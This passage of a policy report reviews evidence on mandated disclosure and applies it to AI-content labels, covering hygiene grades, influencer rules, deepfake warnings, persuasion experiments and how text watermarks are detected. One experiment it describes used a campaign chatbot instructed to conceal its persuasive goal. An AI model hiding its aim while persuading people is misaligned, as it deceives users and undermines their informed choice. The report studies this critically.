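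Craswell also distinguishes the static goal of helping people choose among products already on sale from the dynamic goal of giving sellers a reason to improve their products. Let *s* be the true quality of a product, such as its safety, and *r* a buyer's estimate of it. A disclosure meets the static goal if it moves *r* closer to *s*, and the dynamic goal if it moves ∂*r*/∂*s*, the rate at which the estimate changes with true quality, closer to 1. When that rate is below 1, a seller who makes a product safer doesn't get full credit from buyers, and so has too little reason to do it.

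If the hotel replaces an AI picture of an imaginary room with an accurate AI picture of a real one, the picture becomes much more truthful, but the AI label stays the same. Guests who go by the label will not notice the improvement, so the label gives the hotel no reason to make it.

Sheff (2013), in *Disclosure as Distribution*, objects to describing mandated disclosure as a "failure." Someone who believes that respecting people's autonomy requires informing them can count a disclosure law as a success once people have the information, whatever they do with it. The claim that people have a right to know when a machine made something is an argument of this kind.

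Sheff's other point is for people who do judge disclosure by its costs and benefits. Some people can use a warning far better than others, often through no merit or fault of their own. If a label on the celebrity endorsement saves attentive investors but not hurried or confused ones, adding up the losses shows whether the total fell, but not whether those who missed the label should bear the losses that remain. Sheff thinks that question of responsibility has to come first. But according to *Disclosure as Distribution*, even Ben-Shahar and Schneider concede that disclosure can help naive people when some of its other users are sophisticated, as in securities markets. Similarly, journalists and platforms that read machine-readable marks might protect viewers who never read them.

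### What separates the successes from the failures

*Full Disclosure* (Fung, Graham and Weil, 2007) gives the most detailed account of when disclosure works, based on a close examination of eight American policies. It reports that people use new information if it helps them get something they want, fits the way they already make the decision, and is easy to understand. For the policy to work, the business making the disclosure must also notice that people are responding, care about their response, and be able to change.

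A Los Angeles restaurant has to post a letter grade for hygiene in its window. The grade is familiar to anyone who went to school, and diners see it just as they are deciding where to eat. The sheets that American employers must provide about hazardous chemicals work much less well. Workers in one study understood only about 60 percent of what the sheets contained, and many could neither change jobs easily nor persuade a manager to use a different chemical. The colour-coded terrorism alerts that the United States introduced after 2001 were simple but useless, because people couldn't tell from a change from yellow to orange what might happen or what to do.

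Of the eight policies, only restaurant grades and corporate financial reporting had become a routine part of decisions for both the organizations disclosing the information and the people using it. Bubb notes that Fung, Graham and Weil still judged six of the eight at least moderately effective, but doubts that three quarters of disclosure laws in general work that well.

Bubb adds that a disclosure can work even if people learn nothing from it. In one study, posting calorie counts at Starbucks cut the calories in an average purchase by 6 percent. Customers' knowledge of the counts did not measurably improve, but more of them mentioned calories or health as a reason for their choice. Graphic warnings on cigarette packets also rely on emotion, and by one estimate they reduced the share of Canadians who smoke by 12 to 20 percent. A government that persuades people this way has to know which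 choice is better for them. It can be fairly confident about smoking, but it has no comparable reason to want people to distrust all AI-generated content.

### Restaurant hygiene grades

The Los Angeles restaurant grades are the most famous success for disclosure and also the most disputed. In November 1997, a local television station broadcast hidden-camera footage of dirty restaurant kitchens. County supervisors voted for the grade cards a month later, and the rule took effect in January 1998. *The Effect of Information on Product Quality* (Jin and Leslie, 2003) used this sudden change to study 13,544 restaurants, combining inspection results with confidential tax data on revenue.

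The hygiene grade cards raised restaurants' inspection scores by about 5 percent. Revenue had not responded to hygiene scores before the cards, but afterwards a restaurant earned about 5 percent more with an A than with a B. Inspectors might have given higher scores only because a bad grade could now ruin a business, so Jin and Leslie also looked at hospital admissions across California. They estimated that the cards had reduced admissions for foodborne illness by 20 percent, more than they could explain by diners moving to cleaner restaurants, so the kitchens themselves must have improved.

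Sixteen years later, *New Evidence on Information Disclosure through Restaurant Hygiene Grading* (Ho, Ashwood and Handan-Nader, 2019) found that the estimated effect on illness did not hold up under better data and methods. The largest salmonella outbreak in the state's history had struck Southern California shortly before the cards were introduced, so illness was bound to fall afterwards. As a placebo test, Ho and colleagues applied the same analysis to nearby counties that had not changed their grading and found the same "effect". A few outbreaks also cause most hospital admissions for foodborne illness, so a study covering only a few years is prone to false positives.

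Jin and Leslie (2019) replied that the decline in Los Angeles was still pronounced relative to central and northern California, though not relative to the rest of southern California. A fading regional outbreak would produce this pattern. The grades could also have produced it if they had reduced illness throughout the region at once, but Handan-Nader and Ho (2019) challenged that idea in a further response. The outbreak seems the simpler explanation. But Ho and colleagues did not prove that the grades had no effect on illness, because their improved tests were too weak to detect even a substantial effect. The dispute about hospitalizations also does not affect the finding that customers' spending began to follow the grades.

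The results of restaurant grading elsewhere depend on how well inspectors do their work. Bubb reports an earlier study by Ho in which nearly every restaurant in San Diego got an A, while a New York restaurant's score in one year was a poor predictor of its score the next. But Food Safety News' *Letter grades for restaurants helped reduce Salmonella illnesses in New York City* (2018) describes a study by Melanie Firestone and Craig Hedberg, which found that the city's rate of salmonella infection fell by 5.3 percent a year relative to the rest of the state in the five years after grading began, compared with the five years before. Something else in the city could also have changed, so this is moderate evidence at best.

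The prominence of a disclosure also matters. Dai and Luca (2020), in *Digitizing Disclosure*, found that customers responded when restaurant hygiene scores appeared online, and responded more to a conspicuous alert. This favours a warning that interrupts the clerk's video call over a small icon in the corner of the screen.

### Why voluntary disclosure may not be enough

Maricopa County in Arizona made posting restaurant grades voluntary in 2011, and *Incomplete Disclosure* (Bederson, Jin and colleagues, 2016) found that only 58 percent of inspections led to a posted grade. This is less disclosure than theory predicts. If customers assumed the worst about a restaurant that hid its grade, every restaurant except the dirtiest would post one, and the law would not have to require it.

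Salad dressing is a clearer example. Before a 1990 law made nutrition labels compulsory in the United States, makers of low-fat dressings generally provided them and makers of fatty ones did not. Shoppers could have inferred that unlabelled dressings were fatty. But Bubb reports that sales of the fattiest dressings fell significantly once they had to carry labels, which suggests that many shoppers had not made that inference. Voluntary AI labels would have the same weakness if viewers did not suspect that unlabelled videos were AI-generated. The compulsory dressing labels also worked because manufacturers complied with the law, whereas swindlers will not comply with a law requiring AI labels.

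### Loans, calories and credit cards

Payday lenders make small, expensive loans that borrowers are supposed to repay from their next wages, but many borrowers renew them repeatedly. Marianne Bertrand and Adair Morse ran a field experiment, published in 2011, in which borrowers at a national chain received their cash in envelopes printed with different information. The most effective version showed in dollars how the fees would add up over three months, next to the cost of borrowing the same sum on a credit card. It reduced borrowing from the chain over the following four months by about 11 percent. Most of the borrowing continued, even though the envelope was simple, arrived with the money and offered a comparison, and so met most of the conditions in *Full Disclosure*.

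Calorie labels have a much smaller effect on average than the Starbucks study suggests. The 2025 Cochrane review, which pooled 25 studies, estimated that people choose about 1.8 percent fewer calories when they see the labels, or about 11 fewer calories in a 600-calorie meal. That reduction could still be worthwhile for a cheap measure that reaches millions of people every day, but it would not solve obesity.

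In *Response to Disclosurites*, Ben-Shahar and Schneider urge defenders of disclosure to look for measures that address the underlying problem more directly. A 2009 American law on credit cards provides an unusually fair test of that advice because it combined disclosure with direct regulation. It limited certain fees and required monthly statements to show how much interest a customer would save by repaying the balance within 36 months instead of making minimum payments. Sumit Agarwal and colleagues examined 160 million accounts, using small business cards, which the law did not cover, as a comparison group.

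The fee limits cut borrowing costs by 1.6 percent of average balances a year, and by more than 5.3 percent for customers with poor credit scores. Banks did not make up the difference by charging more interest or lending less. Agarwal and colleagues put the saving at $11.9 billion a year. The repayment notice slightly increased the share of customers who paid the suggested amount, with no detectable change in total repayments. Like the fee limits, a British-style refund rule protects people who never read disclosures. Both depend on legislators knowing which practice to stop, which was easier with over-limit fees than it would be with AI content, because people use the same tools for fraud and for jokes.

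### Retouched photographs

Since 2017, France has required advertisers to print "photographie retouchée" (retouched photograph) on commercial pictures in which software has altered a model's figure. Israel and Norway have similar rules. Lawmakers hoped that viewers would stop comparing themselves to a model's body if they knew it had been altered.

A 2020 review by Danthinne, Giorgianni and Rodgers found little experimental evidence that labels on altered images protect viewers' body image. Some labels may do harm. Marika Tiggemann and colleagues showed young women fashion advertisements with no notice, a general notice, or a notice naming the parts of the body that had been altered. The specific notice made women who often compared their looks with other people's feel worse about their own bodies. This may be because it directed their attention to those parts, since an eye-tracking study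 from the same research group found that a specific notice drew viewers' eyes to the parts it named.

The label can fail even when viewers understand it perfectly, because they make the comparison whether or not they believe the picture. AI labels should work better where the harm depends on a false belief, as it does for the clerk on the video call, but not where someone is humiliated by a fake that every viewer knows is fake.

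### Paid posts by influencers

Influencers, people who earn money from their followers on social media, profit from hiding the payments they have to disclose, and outsiders often cannot tell that they were paid. Their advertising also resembles deceptive AI content in this way.

Influencers comply poorly with rules requiring them to disclose sponsorship. *How Much Influencer Marketing is Undisclosed?* (Ershov, He and Seiler, 2025) analyzed more than 100 million Twitter posts and estimated that 96 percent of sponsored posts did not disclose the sponsorship. The most cautious method gave 82 percent. The share fell only slightly over time despite stronger enforcement. These estimates depend on software correctly recognizing hidden advertisements, but only a very large error would change the conclusion that most sponsored posts were undisclosed. The Netherlands has registered its larger influencers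 since 2022, yet *Across Platforms and Languages* (2024) also describes influencer marketing as largely undisclosed or wrongly disclosed.

The law makes some difference. *Influencer Self-Disclosure Practices on Instagram* (Bertaglia, Goanta and colleagues, 2024) followed 400 creators in the United States, Brazil, Germany and the Netherlands over more than ten years, and found that differences in disclosure were directly connected with national legislation. Individual warnings also help. *Regulatory Warnings and Endorsement Disclosures on Social Media* examines nearly 150,000 Instagram posts from before and after the Federal Trade Commission sent notices to certain influencers. Those who received a notice disclosed more, and so did others under its jurisdiction who had not. An authority that contacts a few dozen visible advertisers about missing AI labels might influence many more, though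 it will have less effect on people who post under false names.

Influencers fear that they will lose their audience if they disclose sponsorships, and the evidence on this is mixed. Likes and comments fell for influencers who received the commission's notices. Bertaglia and colleagues found that sponsored posts got less engagement than others, but that properly disclosing the sponsorship did not reduce it further. MediaCat's *Study* mentions a meta-analysis of earlier studies that found disclosure had no significant direct effect on marketing results. If disclosure has so little effect, that is reassuring for honest advertisers, but it also suggests that many followers ignore the disclosures.

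Disclosure rules had more worrying results in Germany. *The Effects of Advertising Disclosure Regulations on Social Media* (Ershov and Mitchell, 2025) compared German influencers with Spanish ones as Germany tightened its rules. The Germans added many more disclosures, as intended, but the amount of sponsored content rose by 12 percent. Undisclosed advertising also increased, according to Rotman's *When ad transparency backfires*, an account from Mitchell's university. It may have increased because followers who expect advertisements to be labelled take unlabelled posts for sincere advice, which makes hidden advertising more valuable. FIRE predicts the same misplaced trust in unlabelled deepfakes. The German result makes that prediction more plausible, but paid recommendations and synthetic video are different enough that it needs to be tested directly.

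### Perverse responses

Disclosure can also make the person disclosing behave worse. In an experiment that Daylian Cain, George Loewenstein and Don Moore published in 2005, people estimated the value of coins in a jar with help from advisers who had seen it close up. Some advisers earned more if the estimate was accurate, and others if it was high. Those paid for accuracy suggested about $16 on average. Those paid for high estimates suggested about $20 if their incentive was secret, and about $24 if they had to disclose it. The estimators discounted the advice, but not enough to offset the extra exaggeration, so disclosure left them worse off.

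Cain and colleagues suggest that advisers felt free to exaggerate once they had warned people, and that some exaggerated more because they expected people to discount their advice. An advertiser who has labelled a synthetic customer as AI-generated might likewise feel free to exaggerate the customer's claims.

California's Proposition 65, which voters passed in 1986, shows how penalties can produce too many warnings. Businesses must warn people before exposing them to any of about 900 chemicals that the state has linked to cancer or reproductive harm. A missing warning can cost up to $2,500 a day, and private parties can sue over it, whereas an unnecessary warning costs almost nothing. Cautious businesses therefore post warnings widely, including in car parks and hotels, and visitors cannot tell serious hazards from trivial ones. Article 50 creates a milder version of this incentive, because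 it penalizes missing labels but not unnecessary ones. A hotel that is unsure whether its editing software did more than brighten a photograph has good reason to label the whole gallery.

In January 2023, sesame became a major allergen that American food labels must declare. Bakeries that handled sesame would have had to clean their equipment thoroughly to keep stray seeds out of their other products. Some instead added a little sesame flour to bread that had never contained it and listed it as an ingredient. This was legal, but it left people with sesame allergies fewer foods they could eat. Proving that a photograph is free of AI may also become expensive as cameras and editing programs apply AI by default. A business might then find it easier to use AI on all its images and label them accordingly.

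CLS Blue Sky Blog's *The Hidden Work of Securities Disclosures* argues that preparing disclosures improves the conduct of investment funds even if investors don't read them. The work gives lawyers more authority inside the fund, and annual reviews force managers to compare what they do with what they have told the public. Writing "AI-generated" under a picture requires much less thought. A rule that made a hotel certify that its picture showed a real room would come closer to having the same effect.

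### Conditions that AI labels can be tested against

The evidence suggests that a disclosure must meet six conditions to be useful. People must find it simple, be able to compare items with it, see it when they are choosing, and be able to act on it. Someone must be able to check it, and it should give the discloser a reason to behave better.

| Condition | Restaurant grade | Influencer's notice | AI-origin label |
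|---|---|---|---|
| Simple | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Comparable | Yes, from A to C | Barely; present or absent | Barely; present or absent |
| Seen at the moment of choice | Yes, in the window | Yes, if the influencer complies | Yes, if visible; a hidden mark needs software |
| Tied to an available action | Eat elsewhere | Discount the recommendation | Varies with the case |
| Checkable | Yes, by inspection | With difficulty, because payment is private | Partly, if the provider's mark survives |
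| Improves the discloser's conduct | Probably, though the effect on illness is disputed | Little sign of it | Doubtful |

On its face, then, a visible AI label clearly meets only the conditions of simplicity and timing, and even simplicity poses a difficulty. *Sunlight Solution*, The American Prospect's review of *Full Disclosure*, lists generally agreed measures among the book's preconditions for success. Health inspectors can agree on a refrigerator's temperature, but there is much less agreement on how much AI editing makes a photograph AI-generated.

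The four cases differ most in what people can do with the label. The clerk can hang up and call the chief financial officer on a known number, and viewers of the satirical video lose nothing by disbelieving the confession. The label helps the investors and the hotel guest much less, since it doesn't show whether the fund or the room exists.

Conduct is the hardest condition to meet. A restaurant graded C can clean its kitchen and earn an A. A hotel can lose its AI label by hiring a photographer, but this helps guests only if the photograph is more accurate than the AI image. The thief on the video call has no reason to make a similar change, because an honest call would bring in no money.

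## What AI labels do to belief, persuasion and trust

A visible AI label may not change what people think or do, even if it is simple and appears at the right moment. Researchers usually test this by showing everyone the same content, labeling it for some people chosen at random, and comparing the groups' answers. They have measured opinions on policy, belief in factual claims, willingness to share a post, and trust in whoever made it. A label can change one of these without changing the others.

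### Persuasion by written arguments

*Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects* (Gallegos, Shani and colleagues, 2025) reports a July 2024 experiment in which 1,601 Americans read an argument for one of four policies, such as letting colleges pay student athletes. OpenAI's GPT-4o wrote all the arguments. The researchers told some readers that the author was an expert AI model, told others that it was a human policy expert, and told the rest nothing. Readers rated their support for the policy from 0 to 100 before and after reading.

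The arguments raised support by 9.74 points on average. The AI label made a difference of 0.11 points compared with no label, and given the margin of error, it could have reduced persuasion by at most about 1.7 points. The label also did not significantly change how accurate readers thought the argument was or whether they would share it. Almost 95 percent of those who saw the label believed that AI was the author, so they had not overlooked it.

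Two features of the experiment could have hidden a real effect. The label described the AI as an "expert", which no disclosure law requires and which may have offset some distrust. The arguments also relied on evidence and logic, whose strength doesn't depend on who wrote them. Gallegos and colleagues expect labels to reduce persuasion more for AI messages meant to sound personal.

Other researchers have found such a penalty. *Persuasion with Large Language Models*, a survey of the field by Noels, Rogiers and colleagues (2024), describes an experiment by Teigen and colleagues in which people found arguments significantly less persuasive under an AI label than under a human one, especially if the human was supposedly an expert. The findings differ partly because the studies compare the AI label with different things. Naming a human expert adds authority, so the gap between the two labels includes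 a bonus for the expert as well as any penalty for the AI. Disclosure laws leave human work unlabelled, so the relevant comparison is between an AI label and no label, where Gallegos and colleagues found almost no difference.

### Disclosing what the speaker wants

Rauchfleisch and Jungherr tested the EU's label in the last week of July 2026, just before Article 50 took effect. Each of their 1,500 British participants discussed one of 60 policies with a chatbot that presented itself as campaign outreach. The table shows the average change in support on a 100-point scale.

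| What participants saw | Change in support |
|---|---|
| No notice | 12.6 points |
| A notice that the content was AI-generated | 13.1 points |
| The same notice, plus the chatbot's aim and instructions | 6.3 points |

A small experiment can miss a real effect. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr therefore decided in advance what size of effect they would treat as negligible, and their data ruled out any effect of the AI notice larger than 3.7 points in either direction.

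The most likely reason is that people learned nothing new from the notice. In every group, including the one with no notice, 98 to 99 percent said afterwards that they had been talking to an AI chatbot. Almost 30 percent of those who saw no notice wrongly remembered seeing one. Among those who did get the notice, 98 percent recalled it correctly, so few people missed it.

By contrast, the fuller notice revealed something the chatbot was hiding. Psychologists have long found that people resist persuasion more when they recognize it. Consistent with this, participants who saw the fuller notice argued back more, rated the conversation as more manipulative and felt colder towards the chatbot, though they were no angrier. They also supported stronger penalties for the campaign behind it. The estimated effect went in the same direction for all 60 policies.

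This makes disclosure of intent a promising alternative to a bare AI label, but a real law might achieve less. The notice quoted the chatbot's instructions, including one to conceal its goal. That instruction may have put people off more than the goal itself, and the experiment cannot separate the two effects. A campaign that openly stated its purpose would have no such instruction to reveal. People may also get used to these notices. However, participants had to exchange at least two rounds of messages. Outside an experiment, some people would leave as soon as they read the notice, so it would protect them more.

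Disclosing intent weakens good arguments as well as bad ones, so a health authority using a chatbot to encourage vaccination might also persuade fewer people. It also depends on the deployer telling the truth. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr want such disclosures to be binding and open to audit, which could work for a registered political campaign, but a swindler would present a chatbot as an impartial financial adviser.

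### Belief in images and headlines

Rauchfleisch and Jungherr warn that their result may not apply to social media feeds, where people often don't know who or what made a picture. A label there gives them new information, and experiments find that it affects belief.

Wittenberg and colleagues ran two experiments in late 2023 with 7,579 Americans. Each participant saw one social media post with an AI-generated image that journalists or fact-checkers had found misleading. In the first experiment, an "AI-generated" label reduced belief in the post's claim by 0.14 standard deviations, enough to move a typical viewer from the 50th to about the 44th percentile of the unlabelled group. A label calling the image manipulated reduced belief by 0.27 standard deviations. In the second experiment, a label stating both that AI had generated the image and that it could mislead people reduced belief by 0.34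 standard deviations, which would move the typical viewer to about the 37th percentile.

The plain AI label had no significant effect in either experiment on whether people said they would share the post, like it, comment on it or look for more information. People share things because they are funny or surprising as well as because they believe them. In the first experiment, labels that did not mention AI, such as "manipulated", reduced sharing. If a government mainly wants to slow the spread of misleading images, "AI-generated" may be the wrong wording.

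All of these images were misleading, so a viewer who distrusted everything with a label would have looked well informed. In *That's another doom I haven't thought about*, Höltervennhoff, Ricker and colleagues (2025) also included true claims and human-made images to test whether labels improve people's judgment. They showed 24 posts to each of 1,354 people in the EU and the United States, with six posts for each combination of true or false claim and AI or human-made image. One group saw no labels, another saw correct labels on all the AI images, and a third saw labels that were sometimes wrong.

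Labels helped people reject false claims illustrated with AI images, raising the rate of correct rejection from 82.1 to 84.9 percent. But people in the groups that saw labels were also less likely to believe true claims illustrated with AI images, and more likely to believe false claims illustrated with human-made ones. They seem to have treated the label as a judgment of whether the claim was true, although it only described how the image was made.

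The researchers summarized these gains and losses with a standard measure of how well a person separates true from false:

*d′ = z(H) − z(F)*

Here *H* is the share of true claims the person accepts, *F* is the share of false claims they accept, and *z* converts each share into a position on the normal curve. Someone who accepts true and false claims equally often scores zero. The average was 0.47 without labels and 0.41 with them. People therefore distinguished true claims from false ones slightly less well with labels, though the difference was only just statistically significant.

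The result depends partly on the mix of posts. In this experiment, half the claims with AI images were true, so distrusting them all was a poor strategy. That strategy would work better on a feed where most realistic AI images were deceptive, and worse on one full of harmless illustrations. A law that requires labels on a wide range of innocent content therefore makes the label a less useful guide to deception.

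*People are skeptical of headlines labeled as AI-generated* (Altay and Gilardi, 2024) found similarly indiscriminate distrust of text. In two experiments, 4,976 people in the United States and Britain rated either the accuracy of news headlines or their willingness to share them. In the first experiment, an AI label lowered ratings by 2.66 percentage points, whereas a "false" label lowered them by 9.33. The AI label lowered ratings of true headlines about as much as false ones, and it had the same effect on headlines written by people as on those written by AI.

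The second experiment investigated why. Some participants read that "AI-generated" meant a journalist had written the article and AI had improved its style. A second group read that AI had written a first draft, and a third that AI had chosen the topic and written everything. The label reduced ratings only in the third group and among people who got no explanation, which suggests that people assume the most extensive use of AI unless told otherwise. Guests may make the same assumption about a labelled hotel picture in which AI has only removed a passer-by. Villegas Bravo's proposal that labels should identify the synthetic part would help prevent this.

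Most of these experiments used volunteers from online panels, who may not be typical of the public. But *AI labeling reduces the perceived accuracy of online content* (2025) reports a similar result from a probability sample of British adults. Labelling an article as AI-generated made it seem less accurate but had limited effects beyond that.

### Deepfakes that influence people who know they are fake

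Labelling deepfakes rests on the assumption that people will disregard a video once they know it is fake. Clark and Lewandowsky (2026), in *The continued influence of AI-generated deepfake videos despite transparency warnings*, tested this in three experiments with 175, 275 and 223 people. In the first two, participants watched a fictional official apparently admit to taking a bribe. In the third, a fictional vegan influencer apparently confessed to eating meat. Some participants first saw a warning that the video was a deepfake. In the second experiment, others saw only a reminder that deepfakes exist.

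The table gives the share of participants in the second and third experiments who thought the person was guilty and cited the video as a reason.

| Video | No warning | General warning | Specific warning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bribery, deepfake | 86% | 63% | 47% |
| Bribery, real recording of an actor | 90% | 82% | 66% |
| Eating meat, deepfake | 88% | Not tested | 56% |
| Eating meat, real recording of an actor | 83% | Not tested | 79% |

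The specific warning almost halved the share of viewers who relied on the fake bribery confession. But 47 percent of warned viewers still relied on it, much more than the 10 percent who found the official guilty after watching a version in which background noise covered the incriminating words. Some of the people who ignored the warning presumably did not believe it. That cannot be the whole explanation, because in each experiment about half of the warned viewers who agreed that the video was fake still used it to conclude that the person was guilty.

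These viewers may have been less irrational than they seem. They knew nothing about the official except what the experiment told them, and some may have taken the confession as a clue within a made-up story. Clark and Lewandowsky accept that they cannot rule this out. Voters watching a fake of a real candidate would have other information to draw on, but also existing loyalties and dislikes. The groups in the table were also small, with 34 to 60 people each.

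Falsely calling the real bribery video a deepfake also reduced the share of people who relied on it, from 90 to 66 percent, which is direct evidence for the liar's dividend. The general warning made people less sure of the official's guilt but no more likely to think the video was fake. Clark and Lewandowsky recommend against such warnings because they seem to spread distrust to all video.

Researchers have looked for ways to strengthen the specific warning. *Credibility attacks do not enhance the impact of deepfake warnings* reports an experiment in which a deepfake showed a supposed witness accusing somebody of a crime. Adding reasons to doubt the witness did not make the warning more effective.

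A correction may also fail to remove the dislike that a deepfake caused. According to PsyPost's *Deepfake videos degrade political reputations*, a news report on research in the United States and the Netherlands, fact-checks made viewers less likely to believe deepfakes of politicians but did not repair the politicians' reputations. Most of the damage faded within a week. A label on the satirical video might therefore stop people believing the candidate's confession without restoring their opinion of the candidate. This would matter most if the clip spread just before the vote.

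### Whether unlabelled content gains credibility

When platforms put warnings on some false stories, people may come to trust stories without them, which psychologists call the implied truth effect. Gordon Pennycook and colleagues found this effect with fact-checkers' warnings, apparently because readers assumed that a story without a warning had passed a check. FIRE and other critics of labelling laws predict that AI labels will have the same effect.

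Evidence is divided on whether labelling some content as AI-generated makes people trust unlabelled content more. Höltervennhoff and colleagues found this effect for false claims with human-made images. Altay and Gilardi found no significant change in how people rated unlabelled headlines in either of their two experiments. In the second, they had promised participants that every AI-generated headline would be labelled, which should have made the others look more trustworthy. One possible explanation is that people treat a photograph as evidence that something happened, so learning that it is probably genuine makes the claim more convincing, while learning that a person wrote a headline does not. No experiment has tested this explanation directly, but Rijsbosch and colleagues cite other recent research in which labels increased belief in unlabelled, misleading AI content.

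The effect that Höltervennhoff and colleagues found would be a problem even if everyone obeyed the disclosure rules. The false claims that became more believable came with human-made images, which no AI labelling rule covers. A hotel with a misleading photograph could therefore benefit from the labels on its competitors' AI pictures.

People cannot make up for missing labels by looking harder. In a British experiment described in *Experiment reveals limited ability to spot deepfakes, even with prior warnings* (Hedrih, 2024), only 21.6 percent of participants could pick out the one deepfake among five videos, compared with the 20 percent expected from guessing. Wrong labels are hard to catch for the same reason. *EEG and Eye-Tracking Evidence That AI Disclosure Shapes Face Evaluation* (Mitrevska, Donat and colleagues, 2026) reports no clear difference in the brain activity of 30 people when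 they looked at real and AI-generated faces, but their responses did change with the label. Faces with a wrong label prompted some re-evaluation, yet the paper concludes that viewers have little basis for rejecting an inaccurate label.

### The trust penalty for disclosing

Labels can also reduce trust in people who disclose that they used AI. *The transparency dilemma* (Schilke and Reimann, 2025) reports this effect in 13 experiments, with more than 5,000 participants, according to the University of Arizona's *Disclosing AI use can backfire, research shows*. Trust apparently fell because participants saw the use of AI as less legitimate.

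The loss of trust from disclosing AI use did not depend on how the person worded the disclosure or on whether it was voluntary or compulsory. This is a problem for labelling laws, because people hold a label even against someone who had no choice about it. The penalty was smaller among people who liked technology and thought AI was accurate. Being exposed by somebody else reduced trust more than disclosing did. Disclosure is therefore safer for someone who expects to be caught, but not necessarily for anyone else. The University of Arizona's *Being honest about using AI at work makes people trust you less* says that the penalty may or may not fade as AI becomes more common.

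In an older experiment described by Mitrevska and colleagues, Maurice Jakesch and colleagues showed participants Airbnb profiles written by people, but told some participants that AI had written them. This lowered trust only when participants thought they were looking at a mixture of AI and human profiles. Booking websites now contain a similar mixture of photographs and AI pictures, so an honest hotel that labels an accurate AI picture may lose guests to a competitor that labels nothing.

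Customers can also become suspicious without any label. *Is This Book AI-Generated?* (Dibia, 2026) examined 863 critical Amazon reviews of bestselling books and found that 4.4 percent complained of AI authorship, compared with 35 percent for books about generative AI. Some of these reviewers had real evidence, such as an author who did not seem to exist, but others used "AI-generated" as an insult for shallow writing. An author who discloses nothing therefore does not entirely avoid the penalty.

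Some of this distrust is reasonable. If AI-generated books are worse on average, a reader who knows nothing else about a book should expect less of it. The experiments by Altay and Gilardi suggest that much of the penalty comes from readers' mistaken beliefs about how much AI did, which more detailed labels might correct. However, *Unspectacular Feed* (LeeYouk, 2026) cites a study in which detailed disclosures about AI in news articles led readers to check sources more often but reduced their trust and subscriptions, even though readers said they preferred the detail.

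LeeYouk tried a different design, in which creators mark the parts of an image that AI changed and explain why. In a test with 15 creators and 15 viewers, the viewers became more aware of partial edits, but those who approved of the disclosure did not always trust the content more. Germani and Spitale would replace visible AI labels with accounts of how people made a work, and would also teach the public to assess information.

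### Engagement on real platforms

Nearly all of this evidence comes from surveys whose participants knew they were being studied. Data from social networks show what people do when they can scroll past a post.

Labels disclosing AI-generated content reduced engagement with TikTok posts, according to research cited in *AI writing on social media is associated with greater engagement and productivity* (2026). Rijsbosch and colleagues also mention two 2026 studies in which engagement fell for labelled content. In experiments by Wittenberg and colleagues, however, the AI label barely changed what people said they would do. People taking a survey are asked to consider a post carefully, while a label may be enough to make someone scrolling through a feed move on.

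AI content itself does not seem to put people off. *AI writing on social media is associated with greater engagement and productivity* found that LinkedIn posts got more comments and reactions when their authors had used AI to write or edit them than when the same authors had not. Comparing posts by the same author rules out the explanation that more popular people use AI more, but people may still use it for their more important announcements. Together with the TikTok result, the LinkedIn finding suggests that people may like AI content until a label identifies it.

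Platforms tend to show popular posts to more people, so a label that lowers engagement with a harmful deepfake could limit its audience even if it convinced nobody that the video was fake. A harmless animation with the same label would also lose viewers.

### From opinions to fraud

None of these experiments measured whether a label stops people from clicking a fraudulent link, paying for something that does not exist or sending money to a thief. The closest evidence on spending concerns lawful products, such as the news subscriptions. *Beauty Is Human* (2026), a study of how people judge AI-generated art, has no purchase data and suggests willingness to pay as a topic for later research.

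Legal advice is a little closer, because following it has consequences. A survey by Noels and colleagues describes an experiment by Schneiders and colleagues in which people were more willing to act on an AI system's legal advice than on a lawyer's, but only when they did not know the source. The survey also describes a study by Böhm and colleagues in which people thought an adviser less competent when they learned it was AI but were just as willing to use its advice. Both studies recorded what people said they would do, and neither involved fraud.

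The persuasion experiments probably understate how much a label could help the clerk on the video call. An argument for paying student athletes is equally strong whether a person or an AI wrote it, so readers can reasonably ignore the label. But an order to pay a new supplier is valid only if it comes from the chief financial officer. Clark and Lewandowsky's participants kept relying on a video they knew to be fake, but a wrong answer had no consequences for them, whereas the clerk could lose the company millions and has an easy way to check.

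Other differences make labels look less useful against fraud. Participants in experiments are calm and have time to read, while a fraudster creates urgency and can explain a warning away. The fake chief financial officer might say that the company's new video software puts an AI notice on every call. The clerk would probably believe this explanation if genuine calls often carried such a notice because the software had touched up somebody's face or background.

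Investors could explain away the label on the celebrity endorsement even more easily, because honest synthetic endorsements would carry the same one. They could notice the label, believe it and still send money. In the nearest comparison, the images that Höltervennhoff and colleagues tested, labels reduced the share of people fooled by about a sixth. Knowing who paid for the advertisement and what they stood to gain might help investors more, as it did with the persuasive chatbot, but only if somebody other than the swindler had checked the information.

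Whether labels prevent fraud could be tested directly. Many companies already send their staff fake phishing emails to see who clicks. With suitable consent and safeguards, a company could also place calls in which a synthetic executive requests a money transfer, show a warning on half of them, and compare how many employees start the transfer with and without the warning.

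## Whether marks and labels reach deceptive content

In the experiments on belief, researchers made sure that participants saw a label. On a real platform, a deceptive video gets a label only if the deceiver volunteers one, or if the software that made the video added a mark, the mark survived, and the platform checked for it and told viewers.

### How a detector finds a watermark in text

A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and at many steps several tokens would work equally well. Anthropic's *How Claude’s text watermark works* (2026) gives the example of a sentence about cold weather that could continue with "overcast" or "grey". A text watermark uses a secret key to influence these choices.

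In the simplest design, the key and the preceding words divide the vocabulary at each step into favoured words and the rest, and the model leans towards the favoured ones. Readers notice nothing, but a detector with the key can count the favoured words. Unmarked text also contains some of them by luck, so the detector calculates whether there are too many for luck to explain:

*z = (g − γT) / √(Tγ(1 − γ))*

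Here *T* is the number of words in the passage, *γ* is the share of the vocabulary that the key favours, and *g* is the number of favoured words in the passage. The top of the fraction is how far *g* exceeds the average expected by chance. The bottom is the standard deviation, which measures how much *g* normally varies.

Suppose the key favours half the vocabulary, so *γ* is 0.5, and a 200-word passage contains 130 favoured words. An unmarked passage of that length would contain about 100 on average, with a standard deviation of 7.1, so *z* is about 4.2. Fewer than one unmarked passage in 50,000 would score that high. Suppose instead that a 25-word message contains 16 favoured words. The proportion is almost the same, but an unmarked message would contain 12.5 on average, with a standard deviation of 2.5, so *z* is only 1.4. About one unmarked message in nine would score at least that high.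 An order to pay a new supplier can easily be 25 words long, so a text watermark would not help the clerk much.

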